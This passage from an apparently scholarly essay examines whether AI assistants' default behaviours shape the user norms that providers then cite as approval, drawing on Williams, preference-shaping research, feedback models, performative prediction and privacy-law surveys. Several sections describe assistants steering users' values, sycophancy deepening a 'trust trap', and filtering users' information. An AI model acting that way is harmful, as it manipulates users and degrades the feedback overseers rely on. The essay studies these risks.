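Acceptable rules win approval 90% of the time in every row, so the evidence weakens because unacceptable rules become almost as popular. Exposure could also make approval better evidence than before. If living under an unacceptable rule teaches people what is wrong with it, approval of such rules might fall from 30% to 10%.

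The table also shows why Titelbaum's old idea is right. The provider's confidence before it asks its users has to equal the average of its two possible confidence levels afterward, weighted by their likelihood. In the 30% row, there is a 60% chance of ending at 75% and a 40% chance of ending at 12.5%, which averages 50%. Approval can therefore raise the provider's confidence only if disapproval would have lowered it. When good and bad rules win approval equally often, neither answer should change the provider's confidence.

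These figures are illustrative, but they show how a provider could go wrong in good faith. If it keeps using the 30% figure after exposure has raised the true rate to 80%, it will be 75% confident in its rules when it should be 53% confident. Its surveys would not reveal the mistake, because they would show only that users were happier with its rules than before.

### The charge against AI systems

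Several papers from 2026 make versions of this charge against AI. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that developers train and test their systems as if the people around them would stay the same, when what people want changes as they use a system. They write that a developer that then satisfies the preferences users reveal "shapes people rather than serving them".

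Trivedi and colleagues use an imaginary scenario to show how an independent check could disappear. Junior radiologists learn to read scans with the help of AI annotations, while senior ones get less practice at working unaided and catch fewer of the AI's errors. The AI is then trained on doctors' confirmations of its suggestions, so it learns from people who partly learned from it. As evidence that preferences do shift, they cite research which found that YouTube users moved from milder to more extreme videos and that recommendations could lead people to such videos. But showing that a recommendation can lead someone to a video doesn't show that it changed what they wanted.

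The contrast between shaping people and serving them is also too sharp. A good piano teacher changes what her pupils enjoy and serves them by doing so. But the argument does imply that the pupils' enjoyment is weak evidence of good teaching, since a charming but bad teacher might have taught them to enjoy playing badly.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) think AI systems cannot avoid shaping preferences, and that even asking people what they want can change the answer. In a classic experiment they describe, people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate rather than its mortality rate, although the two figures were equivalent. Other research they review found that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were already weak or uncertain. Few adults grew up with firm views on how a machine should discuss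 their friends, so their preferences about this may be especially easy to change. Kanwal and Tran want developers to look at how a system changes people's preferences over time and whether people endorse those changes on reflection.

A more drastic remedy is to stop treating approval as the target. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would hold AI to standards outside its users' opinions. They would judge relationship advice by whether the relationship recovered, using a measure chosen in advance, rather than by how satisfied people were. They are partly concerned about circular influence, because a model that repeats a user's misconception helps reinforce it. But their main objection is that people's preferences often do harm even when no AI has influenced them, which is a different problem from self-certification.

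Their proposal would still give a provider a check like Roxanne's dipstick. If the assistant's users made up with their friends less often than similar people who had not used it, that would count against the rule, however much the users liked it. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that somebody has to choose which outcome matters, and they let the user's own goal decide. The circularity could return there, because after years of hearing that she was right, a user might care less about making up with her friend than about winning the argument.

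### The objection from upbringing

The main objection to Williams's principle is that everyone gets their first standards from people who have power over them. A liberal school teaches tolerance to children who have to attend by law, and many of them grow up to approve of tolerance and of schools that teach it. If acceptance never counts when power produced it, their approval counts no more than the approval of people indoctrinated by a dictator. The same would be true of the approval of Victorians who came to support married women's property rights partly because of earlier laws.

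Williams conceded most of this. Pupils often start under compulsion, and he thought a good teacher replaces it with other powers of persuasion. He called much successful education "a benign form of seduction". He agreed that a belief is not suspect merely because somebody's power caused it. It becomes suspect if the people who hold it would give it up once they understood where it came from.

To show how a belief might fail, he imagined people at the bottom of a social hierarchy reflecting on what their instructors had taught them. Their thoughts run roughly as follows:

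- The system is basically just.
- We believe this only because people with more power trained us to.
- Those people have the authority to teach it only if the system is just.
- We can explain why they would believe and teach it even if it were false.

By the end, they no longer have any reason to accept what the instructors say about justice. They can still see that the instructors are better off, but nothing now justifies the difference. Belief in mathematics holds up better, because teachers would have little reason to teach it unless it had a good chance of being true, and their lessons also show pupils how to check results for themselves.

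The same reflections separate two of the rules for the quarrel. Suppose the only reason a user believes that good confidants take your side is that assistants always took hers. She trusts assistants on this point because she thinks they are good confidants, which is what is in question. She can also explain why a provider might make an assistant agreeable whether or not that is good for her, because people enjoy agreeable assistants and come back to them. By contrast, a user who has found for himself that hearing the friend's case helps no longer needs to take the assistant's word for it.

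Williams's reply works well for mathematics, but less well for the liberal values in the original objection. Pupils cannot check the value of tolerance the way they check a sum, and Williams accepted that people do not agree on which methods lead to the truth about morality. A liberal state also benefits when its citizens approve of it. The best it can do is let pupils read its critics and practise arguing with their teachers. If they still approve afterwards, their approval rests on more than what the school told them. It would deserve much less weight if the school had taught the same values without doing any of this.

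He therefore ends with a narrower principle than the one he started with. It applies when someone accepts a moral claim *solely* because another party's power led them to accept it, and their acceptance serves that party's interest. Most people's beliefs about friendship do not meet this condition, because they also come from parents, novels and friends. The full charge of self-certification would therefore apply to few users of today's assistants, but it would apply to more if assistants gradually replaced those other sources.

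Williams himself saw another weakness in the test. If people judge the history of a belief by the beliefs they now hold, almost anything will pass. Someone who has come to see any defence of an absent friend as betrayal could learn exactly how an assistant changed her mind and be grateful to it. But if outsiders answer on her behalf, they are only applying their own values. Williams's solution was to begin with people's own beliefs and let each reflection change what they bring to the next. He noted that this sort of questioning often starts when an outside influence reaches a previously fairly closed society.

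Prinz and Rossi, in *Political Realism as Ideology Critique*, are more optimistic than many critics about how far people can get when they start from beliefs that power has shaped. They argue that people can base a theory on facts about existing politics and still imagine something radically different. They combine Williams's account of legitimacy with work on ideology and cognitive bias, which could help people find faults in their own beliefs. With AI, though, somebody would first have to give users a reason to look for those faults.

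### Whether a default coerces

As Williams stated it in 2005, the principle is about coercive power, and it is not obvious that a provider has any. Aytac (2022) points out in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that a state relies on a threat when it indoctrinates children through compulsory schooling. Parents who refuse to send their children may lose custody of them. People who ignore a chatbot's advice face no comparable penalty.

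Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider whether AI rules could coerce people in a milder way. They take coercive power to be the ability to restrict someone's freedom to act as they wish. One of their examples is an assistant that refuses on principle to buy meat. If the user can easily buy it herself or switch to another assistant, the refusal coerces her no more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. It might coerce her if that assistant had become the standard way to shop. Whoever set the rule would then be coercing her through the assistant, much as an abusive partner can control someone through their bank account.

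A default restricts people even less than that refusal does, because a user can override it by asking. By this standard, an assistant that takes a user's side unless she says otherwise does not coerce her. If she does not know she can ask for something else, she is badly informed but not coerced. So critics who accuse providers of coercing users through defaults are mostly wrong.

This weakens the charge of self-certification less than it might seem to, because whether a rule restricts people is a separate question from whether it changes their minds. The user whose assistant will not buy meat may want meat as much as ever, so if she complains, her complaint is good evidence against the rule. The default that takes her side leaves her free to do as she likes, but it may change what she thinks a friend owes her. If it does, her approval of the default becomes less reliable as evidence for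 it.

Aytac argues for a similar separation in the case of states. On this reading, Williams's principle identifies an error in reasoning, that of trusting a source on its own word. People can make that error without anybody dominating them. For example, citizens might accept their rulers' claims because they share an identity with those rulers, and that shared identity might come from how the state treats some other group. State power would then have produced the citizens' acceptance without coercing them. Aytac concludes that the principle is a poor test of whether a state dominates its subjects, and that Williams should have revised it to pick out only cases of domination.

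For AI, it seems better to keep the principle as a test of evidence but drop the claim that any rule that fails it is unjust, since a provider that has shifted its users' tastes may have done them good. The 2002 version helps because it refers to power in general, and a provider clearly has some. In that book, Williams recalls a woman who told him that women in Iran had at least as much power as men, though of a non-political kind. He says even she would not deny that men had more power to interpret the rules that determined how much power women could have. Similarly, users can override many defaults, but the provider decides which ones.

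## The view that it depends on conditions, with a model of the loop

Supporters of the first two views can agree on most of the facts, including that assistants influence their users and that providers cite those users' approval. Those who take a middle view think neither fact settles whether a rule certifies itself, because the answer depends on how the influence works in each case.

Part of their argument is that a ban on influence would rule out too much, since no assistant can avoid influencing its users. Kanwal and Tran describe an attempt by Carroll and colleagues to find a cautious standard for systems that can change people's preferences. The standard accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every version of the person's preferences. Doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect that the standard would often recommend it. Nobody would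 use an assistant that avoided influence by never replying, so the remaining question is which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### Conditions on acceptable influence

One plausible condition is how a value changed, rather than what it changed into. The new value is hard to judge directly because the change also alters the standard the person would judge it by. Suppose two users both come to think that when someone complains about a friend, a confidant should present the friend's side. The first suspected that she was often unfair to people and asked her assistant to argue the other side for a month. The second gradually got used to an assistant that did this because its provider had changed the default without telling anyone. Only the first user directed the change and knew that she could slow, stop or redirect it at any time.

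This condition cannot be strictly necessary, because children direct very little of their own upbringing, and an adult may sensibly enter a treatment programme that she can't leave halfway through. It is not sufficient either. A user could choose an agreeable assistant and remain free to give it up, but never find a reason to because she takes her doubts about it to the assistant itself. Control over a change is better treated as a matter of degree. The second user had less control than the first, but more than a child in a compulsory school.

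The same condition counts against assistants that tie users to their present values. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argued that some experiences transform what a person values. They worry that such an assistant could keep a user from having those experiences.

Kanwal and Tran propose five conditions, which they treat as limits on what a system may do while it tries to improve someone's well-being.

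| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system does not set a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values persistently against one another |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, the person does not reject how things went |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences stay close to where they would have been under some baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | The factual beliefs behind the person's preferences do not become less accurate |
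| Empowerment under uncertainty | When the system is unsure what the person wants, it keeps their options open |

None of these is sufficient. Kanwal and Tran test reflective endorsement by the preferences a person holds at the end, so their test, like Williams's, will pass almost any change that also alters the person's standards. Inner coherence has a similar gap. If a user feels a conflict between wanting comfort and believing in fairness, an assistant could end it by helping her to be fair or by wearing down her belief in fairness, and a measure of the conflict would fall in both cases.

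Epistemic integrity comes closest to being necessary, because people's approval is worth little if it rests on mistakes the system encouraged. Reflective endorsement looks less necessary, since a user may never forgive an assistant for telling her the truth.

Bounded influence is explicitly a matter of degree. At each step, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the preferences expected under the system and those expected under the baseline. They cap both the distance at any single step and the sum of the distances over the whole period. Under the second cap, a shift of 0.01 that lasts 1,000 steps counts as much as a shift of 1 that lasts ten so, oddly, a small lesson that stays with someone for life could count as heavily as a brief upheaval.

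The choice of baseline also matters. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, and they accept that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. For a quarrel, the obvious comparison is a human confidant, but that baseline will move if confidants start to behave more like assistants. Kanwal and Tran do not claim that their five conditions are the only correct ones, and they think requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. That seems right, because an assistant that suggests recipes needs fewer safeguards than one that millions of people consult about their friends.

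These conditions mostly concern what a system does to a person. Whether a provider can learn anything from people's approval also depends on how its rule responds to those people.

### A model with two moving parts

A small model can show what happens when the rule and the norm both move. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Imagine a scale of norms for the quarrel. At 0, people think a good confidant puts the friend's case, and at 1 they think a good confidant takes the user's side. Let *h* be the human norm and *r* the assistant's rule. At each step, the norm moves a fraction α of the way towards the rule, and the rule moves a fraction λ of the way towards the norm:

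*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ + α(*r*ₜ − *h*ₜ)

*r*ₜ₊₁ = *r*ₜ + λ(*h*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

So α measures how easily the rule sways people, and λ measures how readily the provider responds to them. The gap between norm and rule shrinks by the same proportion at every step, while the quantity λ*h* + α*r* stays constant, because any rise in one term exactly matches the fall in the other. The two therefore meet at

(λ*h*₀ + α*r*₀) / (α + λ).

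Suppose people start at 0 and the rule starts at 1. If α and λ are both 0.1, they meet halfway, at 0.5. If the provider is a tenth as responsive, so that λ is 0.01, they meet at 0.91, and people have done nearly all the moving. In both cases the rule and the norm end in agreement. A provider that surveyed its users at that point would find the same approval whether it had moved the rule halfway or barely at all. To tell the two cases apart, it would need a record of what people thought before they used the assistant.

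Now suppose that people also learn from something outside the loop, such as whether their friendships last. At each step, this draws the norm back towards 0 by a fraction *w* = 0.01 of its distance from 0:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ + α(*r*ₜ − *h*ₜ) − *wh*ₜ

This outside pull is a tenth as strong as the rule's, but it eventually brings both the norm and the rule back to 0. The return is much slower when the provider is unresponsive.

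| | Responsive provider (λ = 0.1) | Unresponsive provider (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting point with no outside pull | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Norm and rule after 100 steps with the pull | 0.31 and 0.32 | 0.78 and 0.85 |
| Norm and rule after 500 steps with the pull | 0.04 and 0.05 | 0.56 and 0.61 |
| Steps for the remaining distance to fall by 63% | about 200 | about 1,200 |

The last row gives the slower of the model's two time constants. The faster one describes how quickly norm and rule come together, which takes a few dozen steps at most. After that they travel as a pair, but the outside pull acts only on the norm, which has to drag the rule along behind it. Their joint speed is roughly *w*λ/(α + λ), so a less responsive provider is a heavier load. (The exact time constants are −1/*s* for the two roots of *s*² + (α + λ + *w*)*s* + λ*w* = 0.)

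In this model, norm and rule return only if there is an outside pull and the provider responds. Without the outside pull, they stay wherever they met. If the provider never responds (λ = 0), the rule stays at 1 and the norm settles at α/(α + *w*), or 0.91, where the two pulls balance. When both conditions hold, the return is certain, but its speed depends on how responsive the provider is. If each step were a month, the time constant would be about 17 years for the responsive provider and about a century for the less responsive one. Norm and rule stay close together throughout the return, so a survey at any point would not show how far they still had to move.

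The model leaves out a lot. It gives everyone the same norm, and it assumes that people always move towards a rule, although some might react against it. It also stipulates that the outside influence points towards 0.

### Assistants that learn one person's values

Tomašev and colleagues analyse a richer version of this loop, in which the outside target keeps moving. The core of their model is a pair of equations:

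rate of change of *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

rate of change of *M* = λ(*V* − *M*)

*V* stands for a user's values and *M* for the assistant's running estimate of them. *E*, called the environment, is the values that would serve the user best in current conditions, and *w* is how quickly the user learns from the environment. If *E* stays at 0, these equations are the continuous-time version of the two-variable model with the outside pull.

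In the two-variable model, *r* was one provider's rule for everybody, whereas *M* represents a personal assistant's older picture of its user's own values. The assistant influences her by reflecting that picture back to her, which keeps her close to her past values rather than drawing her towards the provider's opinion.

If the environment drifts at a steady speed *v*, the user trails it by *v*(α + λ)/(λ*w*), and the assistant's estimate trails the user by *v*/λ. The table uses the default settings for λ (0.1), *w* (0.05) and the size of the drift (0.002 per step).

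| Strength of the assistant's influence (α) | User's lag behind the environment | Gap between user and assistant | Chance of using the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 99.8% |
| 0.1 (their default) | 0.08 | 0.02 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 99.8% |

The last column follows from Tomašev and colleagues' assumption that people use an assistant less as its picture of them becomes less accurate. The gap between user and assistant does not depend on α, so use doesn't either. The user's lag grows sixfold from the first row to the last, but she has no reason to trust the assistant less. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". Sycophancy would worsen it in their model by making the gap seem smaller to the user than it is.

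They also ran simulations, by default with 1,000 users whose values varied along 60 dimensions. The simulations added random exploration and a pull towards the average values of each user's friends, and let the environment drift in random directions. Stronger influence from the assistant again left people worse adapted. In other runs the environment jumped, and they counted the steps until average well-being returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as α rose and was especially slow when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

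In one run with a very large jump, a weakly influenced population (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while a strongly influenced one (α = 0.5) remained badly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second population as trapped, but the run ended only 120 steps after the jump, too soon for it to recover. At their default settings, the equations give it a time constant of about 128 steps, compared with 46 for the first population. They also prove that the effects of any single shock eventually die away in this model, so the result is better described as a long delay than as permanent lock-in. However, a society that suffers new shocks before recovering from the last might never catch up.

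Two assumptions limit how far the model applies to real assistants. It assumes that the environment is the right direction for people to move in, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish healthy from harmful change. If a society were turning against human rights, an assistant that held people to their older values might protect them. The model also assumes that the assistant has no knowledge of its own. They prove that under steady drift any increase in the assistant's influence makes things worse, which is unsurprising because it can only pull people towards their past. An assistant that taught people about a changing world would increase *w*, and might do more good than harm.

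Some of their extensions come closer to the case of a provider with one rule for everyone. In one extension, each assistant's estimate also moves towards a fixed set of values chosen by its developer. Suppose two groups have no contact with each other, their own circumstances would lead them to settle at +1 and −1, and the developer's values are at 0. If the assistants move towards the developer's values as fast as they move towards their users', with the other settings as before, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5, half as far apart. They never return to +1 and −1, because the developer's values are fixed.

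Another extension lets the assistant filter what the user learns about the world. If half of what she takes to be the environment is the assistant's picture of her, her lag at the default settings rises from 0.08 to 0.18. The filter both weakens the outside pull and strengthens the assistant's influence.

The environment can also follow the users, as institutions do when they adapt to public opinion. If it moves towards users' average values as fast as users learn from it, then with α at 0.5 it drifts at only a seventh of its former speed. Tomašev and colleagues call this effect "double stagnation". The users' lag falls from 0.24 to about 0.03, so they appear much better adapted, but only because the environment has slowed down with them. An outside standard is therefore a poor check on a rule if the standard follows the people the rule has influenced.

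Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening an assistant's influence and speeding up its learning whenever its user falls far behind the environment. In their simulations, this frees users much sooner. But they accept that a real assistant would need a proxy for the environment, since it could not observe it directly. The user's satisfaction with the assistant would be a bad proxy, because in their model she can be content with it however far behind she has fallen.

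### Rules that are best only for the people they produced

A provider could test its rule against the alternatives to try to avoid these problems, but such a test can mislead. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) explain how in *Performative Prediction*, which studies predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

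A predictive model can be best in two ways. Let θ stand for the model's settings, *D*(θ) for the data that people generate once the model is in use, and loss for how badly the model predicts those data.

- A model θ* is *performatively stable* if no other θ has a lower average loss on the data from *D*(θ*).
- A model θ* is *performatively optimal* if no other θ has a lower average loss when each θ faces the data from its own *D*(θ).

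So a stable model is the best one for the population it produced, while an optimal model does best when every candidate faces the population that it would produce. The distinction carries over to rules for an assistant. Suppose a provider judges its rule by how many quarrels end in reconciliation, and the true figures are as follows. (They are invented.)

| | Among people used to assistants that take their side | Among people used to hearing the friend's case |
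|---|---|---|
| Assistant takes the user's side | 50% | 45% |
| Assistant puts the friend's case | 40% | 65% |

Both rules are stable, because each does better than the other among people who are used to it. Suppose the provider's current rule is to take users' sides. If it tries the other rule on some users, reconciliations fall from 50% to 40%, perhaps because people bristle at an unfamiliar response. The provider then keeps its rule and never discovers that 65% is possible. The trial is honest and measures an outcome rather than anyone's opinion, as Kazeev and Phan recommend, but it fails because the current rule has shaped the people who take part. A longer trial, in which some users live with the other rule until they are used to it, might reveal the 65% rate.

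Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers. A developer can use the data it already has to check whether a model is stable, and those data will never provide evidence against a stable model. It is harder to establish that a model is optimal, because current data generally provide no information about how another model would perform once people had adjusted to it.

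A rule can match the norm it produces without being a good rule. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that even when people react to a published forecast, at least one forecast will still come true, provided that the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. The same reasoning applies to the scale from 0 to 1. If people's eventual norm varies continuously with the rule they live under, at least one rule will match the norm it produces.

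How much this matters depends partly on how strongly people respond. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for well-behaved loss functions, stable and optimal models lie close together when changing the model changes people's behaviour only slightly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a more recent survey, also treats a stable model as a good approximation to an optimal one under certain assumptions.

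But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that this guarantee can be too loose to be useful, and that a stable model can even be the worst one available. In a version of the paper's example, a model has a single setting θ between −1 and 1, people respond by producing the value *z* = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θ*z*. A developer who starts at θ = 1 observes *z* = 0.75, which makes 0.75 the best setting. Once the developer switches to it, people produce 0.5625, so the developer switches again, and the setting keeps moving towards the stable point, 0. Each change is the best response to the latest data, yet the loss rises from −0.25 towards 0, the highest it can be.

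"Optimal" does not mean good for people, either. Perdomo and colleagues give an example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable model forecasts heads with 75% confidence in a certain situation, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and heads comes up 77% of the time. The optimal model is less accurate about the odds but has a lower overall loss because it makes the coin more predictable.

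Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning what people are already like. Researchers call a firm's ability to steer people performative power. If a provider searched for the optimal rule and scored rules by users' satisfaction, it would have a reason to make its users easier to satisfy. It would do better to choose a rule on other grounds and treat satisfaction as one piece of evidence about that rule.

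### How far a weak outside signal can go

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers a more hopeful result. He considers a developer that repeatedly retrains a model on data the model has influenced. The data also contain what he calls a stable signal, a component that does not depend on the model. He proves that retraining can bring the model into line with that signal even if the model's own influence is far stronger. In his example, clicks on a platform are 90% due to where an item is displayed and 10% due to its quality, and the rankings still come to reflect quality. In the simplest version of his setup, the error would shrink by a tenth each round, so about 22 rounds would remove 90% of it.

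If the model's influence is very strong, the result holds only if the developer restrains the model, for instance by penalising extreme predictions. The developer then recovers the direction of the signal, such as which items are better than others, but not its exact size. And in Hardt's equations, a language model that learns only from its own output stays exactly where it started, just as the norm and rule did in the two-variable model when nothing outside acted on them.

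Keeping old data can also slow the correction greatly. Suppose each round of new training text is 10% human writing and 90% the model's own output. If the developer trains only on the latest round, the model's distance from human writing halves in about seven rounds. If the developer also keeps the text from every earlier round, halving the distance eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. A provider that pooled all its past feedback could have a similar problem, because most of that feedback would come from people reacting to its earlier rules.

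Hardt's theorem also assumes that the signal is independent of the model, but it does not require the signal to be good. Video quality and an old prejudice that the platform did not create are both stable signals. In the quarrel example, the signal could be a long-standing conviction that nobody should be condemned without a hearing, or an equally old habit of siding with whoever complains first. A provider that retrained its assistant on users' reactions could end up following either.

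## How far rules change the norms that judge them

In the two-variable model, the outcome depended on how strongly the rule pulled people towards itself and how strongly other influences pulled them back. Nobody has measured either pull for an assistant's default across a whole society. But researchers have tested how far court rulings change what people expect, how far people have picked up words that AI uses unusually often, and how far a chatbot can shift moral and political opinions.

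### Court rulings and expectations of privacy

The justification for American search law may have been circular for more than fifty years. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Since the Supreme Court decided *Katz v. United States* in 1967, judges have had to ask what people expect in order to decide whether the police have carried out a search. *The Role of Empirical Scholarship in Fourth Amendment Privacy Jurisprudence* (Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Eastwood, 2025) describes the two requirements that courts routinely apply: a person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. If both are met, the police generally need a warrant.

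The circle arises because court rulings may shape how much privacy people expect. If judges let the police search rubbish bags, people may stop thinking of their rubbish as private, and later judges can cite that as a reason to allow more searches. The Supreme Court saw the danger in 1979, when it imagined the government announcing on national television that the police could now enter any home without a warrant. People might then expect no privacy at home, and the Court said judges would in that case have to ask what people *ought* to expect. Some critics want courts to give up the test altogether. *Eight Nails into Katz's Coffin* (Etzioni, 2014) argued that the test's sociological and psychological assumptions are untenable.

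In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), Kugler and Strahilevitz pointed out that lawyers had worried about this circularity for decades without testing whether rulings change what people expect. They tested it with *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court decided on 25 June 2014 that the police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. If rulings shape expectations, this one should have, because lower courts had often allowed such searches, the justices were unanimous, and two of the three big television networks led their evening news with the story.

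Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed four separate samples of Americans, just over 4,100 people in total. The first survey took place two weeks before the ruling, and the others a week, one year and two years after it. Participants imagined the police arresting someone for cocaine possession or attempted murder, then said whether that person would reasonably expect the police to do things such as read his text messages or open his backpack. The table gives the average expectation of privacy on a scale from 1 to 5.

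| | Before the ruling | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone searches, everyone | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Phone searches, people who had heard of the ruling | – | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.75 |
| Phone searches, people who had not | – | 2.88 | 2.78 | 2.79 |
| Physical searches, everyone | 2.31 | 2.41 | 2.34 | 2.40 |

The rise in the second survey came from the 40% who said they had heard of the ruling. A year later the rise had disappeared, even among people who still remembered the case. Expectations about physical searches never changed significantly.

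At the end of the three later surveys, Kugler and Strahilevitz told participants what the Court had decided and asked about phones again. Among people who had not heard of the case, the average rose from 2.83 to 3.67, an increase four times as large as the one that followed the ruling itself. Kugler and Strahilevitz thought these participants were largely echoing what the survey had just told them. A researcher who had used only this method would have concluded that courts strongly influence what people expect.

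Their results don't rule out the circle. The ruling gave people more privacy, and people might respond differently to the rulings critics fear, which take it away. Expectations might also shift over ten or twenty years, as people get used to how the police behave. Kugler and Strahilevitz reply that such slow effects may be impossible to test for, because so much else changes too. They add that most people never see a police search and so have little chance to get used to one. This second reply holds for the police but not for AI assistants, because people who use an assistant see its behaviour for themselves.

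The surveys also show that expectations can move for other reasons. When Kugler and Strahilevitz asked whether it would violate people's reasonable expectations for the police to switch on a suspect's laptop camera remotely, the average answer fell from 4.03 in 2014 to 3.75 in 2016. This change was larger than the one that followed *Riley*, and in the opposite direction. They could rule out *Riley* as the cause but did not identify the actual cause.

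A ruling can also push people's views away from it. Five days after *Riley*, the Court decided in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* that a company whose owners objected on religious grounds could leave contraceptives out of its employees' health insurance. On a five-point scale, estimated support for such an exemption rose from 3.74 to 4.17 among the most conservative participants and fell from 1.50 to 1.29 among the most liberal. A year later, both groups had returned close to their starting levels. In the two-variable model, people always move towards a rule, so it doesn't capture the temporary shift away from the ruling among the most liberal participants.

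### What people believe that others think

The circle in search law may have more parts than Kugler and Strahilevitz tested. In *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, Jacobi and Jaeger (2025) distinguish six elements. They write only about courts and the police, but each element has a plausible counterpart for an AI assistant.

| Element in search law | Counterpart for an assistant |
|---|---|
| Judges mistake their own expectations for society's | Developers mistake their own idea of a good confidant for their users' |
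| Rulings change what people expect | Defaults change what people expect |
| A government intrudes more, and people come to expect less privacy | A provider makes a behaviour familiar, then cites people's acceptance of it |
| A government takes advantage of groups that already expect little privacy | A provider relies on the approval of people who have never had a good confidant |
| Rulings discourage new police technology | Early unease about a new behaviour stops developers from trying it |
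| Rulings keep the police from using technology that has since become common | A ban stays in place after people have come to accept the behaviour |

The last two elements would give people too much protection. Jacobi and Jaeger found little evidence that rulings or government action change people's beliefs about privacy, with one exception. They think the first element, that judges confuse society's expectations with their own, is the bigger problem.

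Jacobi and Jaeger (2024) asked 118 American adults to rate how intrusive 20 police methods were, from 0 to 100, according to an earlier version of the work that they presented to fellow law professors. The ratings correlated closely (*r* = 0.77) with those another team had collected for 15 of the methods in 1993. They had no significant correlation with what the Supreme Court had allowed. In 1988, for example, the Court let the police search rubbish left outside a home without a warrant. The average rating for going through rubbish in opaque bags was 45 in 1993 and 58 in the new survey.

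The exception was ten minutes of police questioning on a pavement, which fell from 70 to 46. Jacobi and Jaeger could not tell whether people had absorbed a famous ruling that let the police stop suspects in the street or had got used to the police doing it. With so small a sample, the difference could also partly reflect who took part. But if familiarity is the explanation, this result bears more directly on AI than the others do. Street stops are among the few police methods that ordinary people can watch, and an assistant's default is more like something people see for themselves than a ruling they hear about on the news.

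Jacobi and Jaeger then ran an experiment on the same participants, who read about the police obtaining information from eight new technologies. Each description said how many people thought there was a reasonable expectation of privacy in that information, either as a percentage (23%, 51%, 74% or 89%) or in a phrase such as "a supermajority". Participants who read that a majority expected privacy were more likely to think that people had a right to expect it. The size of the majority made no detectable difference, so 51% had about the same effect as 89%.

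This is how people should respond if norms spread through selection by coordination. It also suggests that an assistant could influence norms without arguing for anything, for example by telling a user that most people in her position would be angry with the friend. A provider that published a survey showing that most users liked its default might win over some of the rest. Still, participants in Jacobi and Jaeger's experiment answered straight after reading the figures, as in the part of the *Riley* surveys where people seemed to repeat what they had just learned. The experiment does not show whether the effect would have lasted a week.

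In *The Real Problem with Katz Circularity*, Donelson (2021) argues that the main worry is that courts may use improperly reduced expectations as a reason to withhold protection, whatever reduced them. Evidence about the influence of rulings does not address this worry. People might give up on privacy because companies collect so much of their data, and a court that cited their resignation would make the same mistake as one that cited the effects of its own rulings. Donelson proposes that courts drop the first requirement of the *Katz* test, so that someone who has stopped expecting privacy could still be entitled to it.

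That remedy might change little in practice. In *Katz Has Only One Step*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr examined cases from 2012 and found that most opinions applying *Katz* did not mention the first requirement, and that it did not affect who won when courts did apply it. Courts would still have to decide what society accepts as reasonable, and society can become resigned in the same way an individual can.

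Donelson's worry also applies to assistants. Suppose a man has learned from years with friends who flatter him, or from a rival company's assistant, that a confidant's job is to agree with him. A provider whose rule has its assistant agree with him too then cites his approval as evidence for the rule. The rule did not produce his approval, so it has not certified itself, but the approval is still poor evidence that the rule is good. An independent check protects a provider from being misled by its own influence, but the provider needs other evidence to guard against being misled by the influence of others.

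### Words people pick up from AI

Grammarians have told English speakers for generations not to split infinitives, but people still do. People learn language more readily from what they hear and read all the time than from rules, and AI now produces a growing share of it. Chatbots overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", so linguists can look for AI's influence in whether people use those words more.

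It is hard to tell from written text whether people have adopted the words that chatbots favour, because a "delve" in an essay may have come straight from ChatGPT. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, therefore studied unscripted speech. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and they compared about 11 million words from before that year with about 11 million from after it, taken from 1,326 episodes of conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology. They looked for 34 words that chatbots favour and found 20, of which 14 had become more common and six less common. "Surpass" rose from about 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words. "Delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3, which was not statistically significant, and "realm" fell. The overall increase was moderate but significant, while synonyms of these words, such as "explore" and "examine", showed no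 clear trend.

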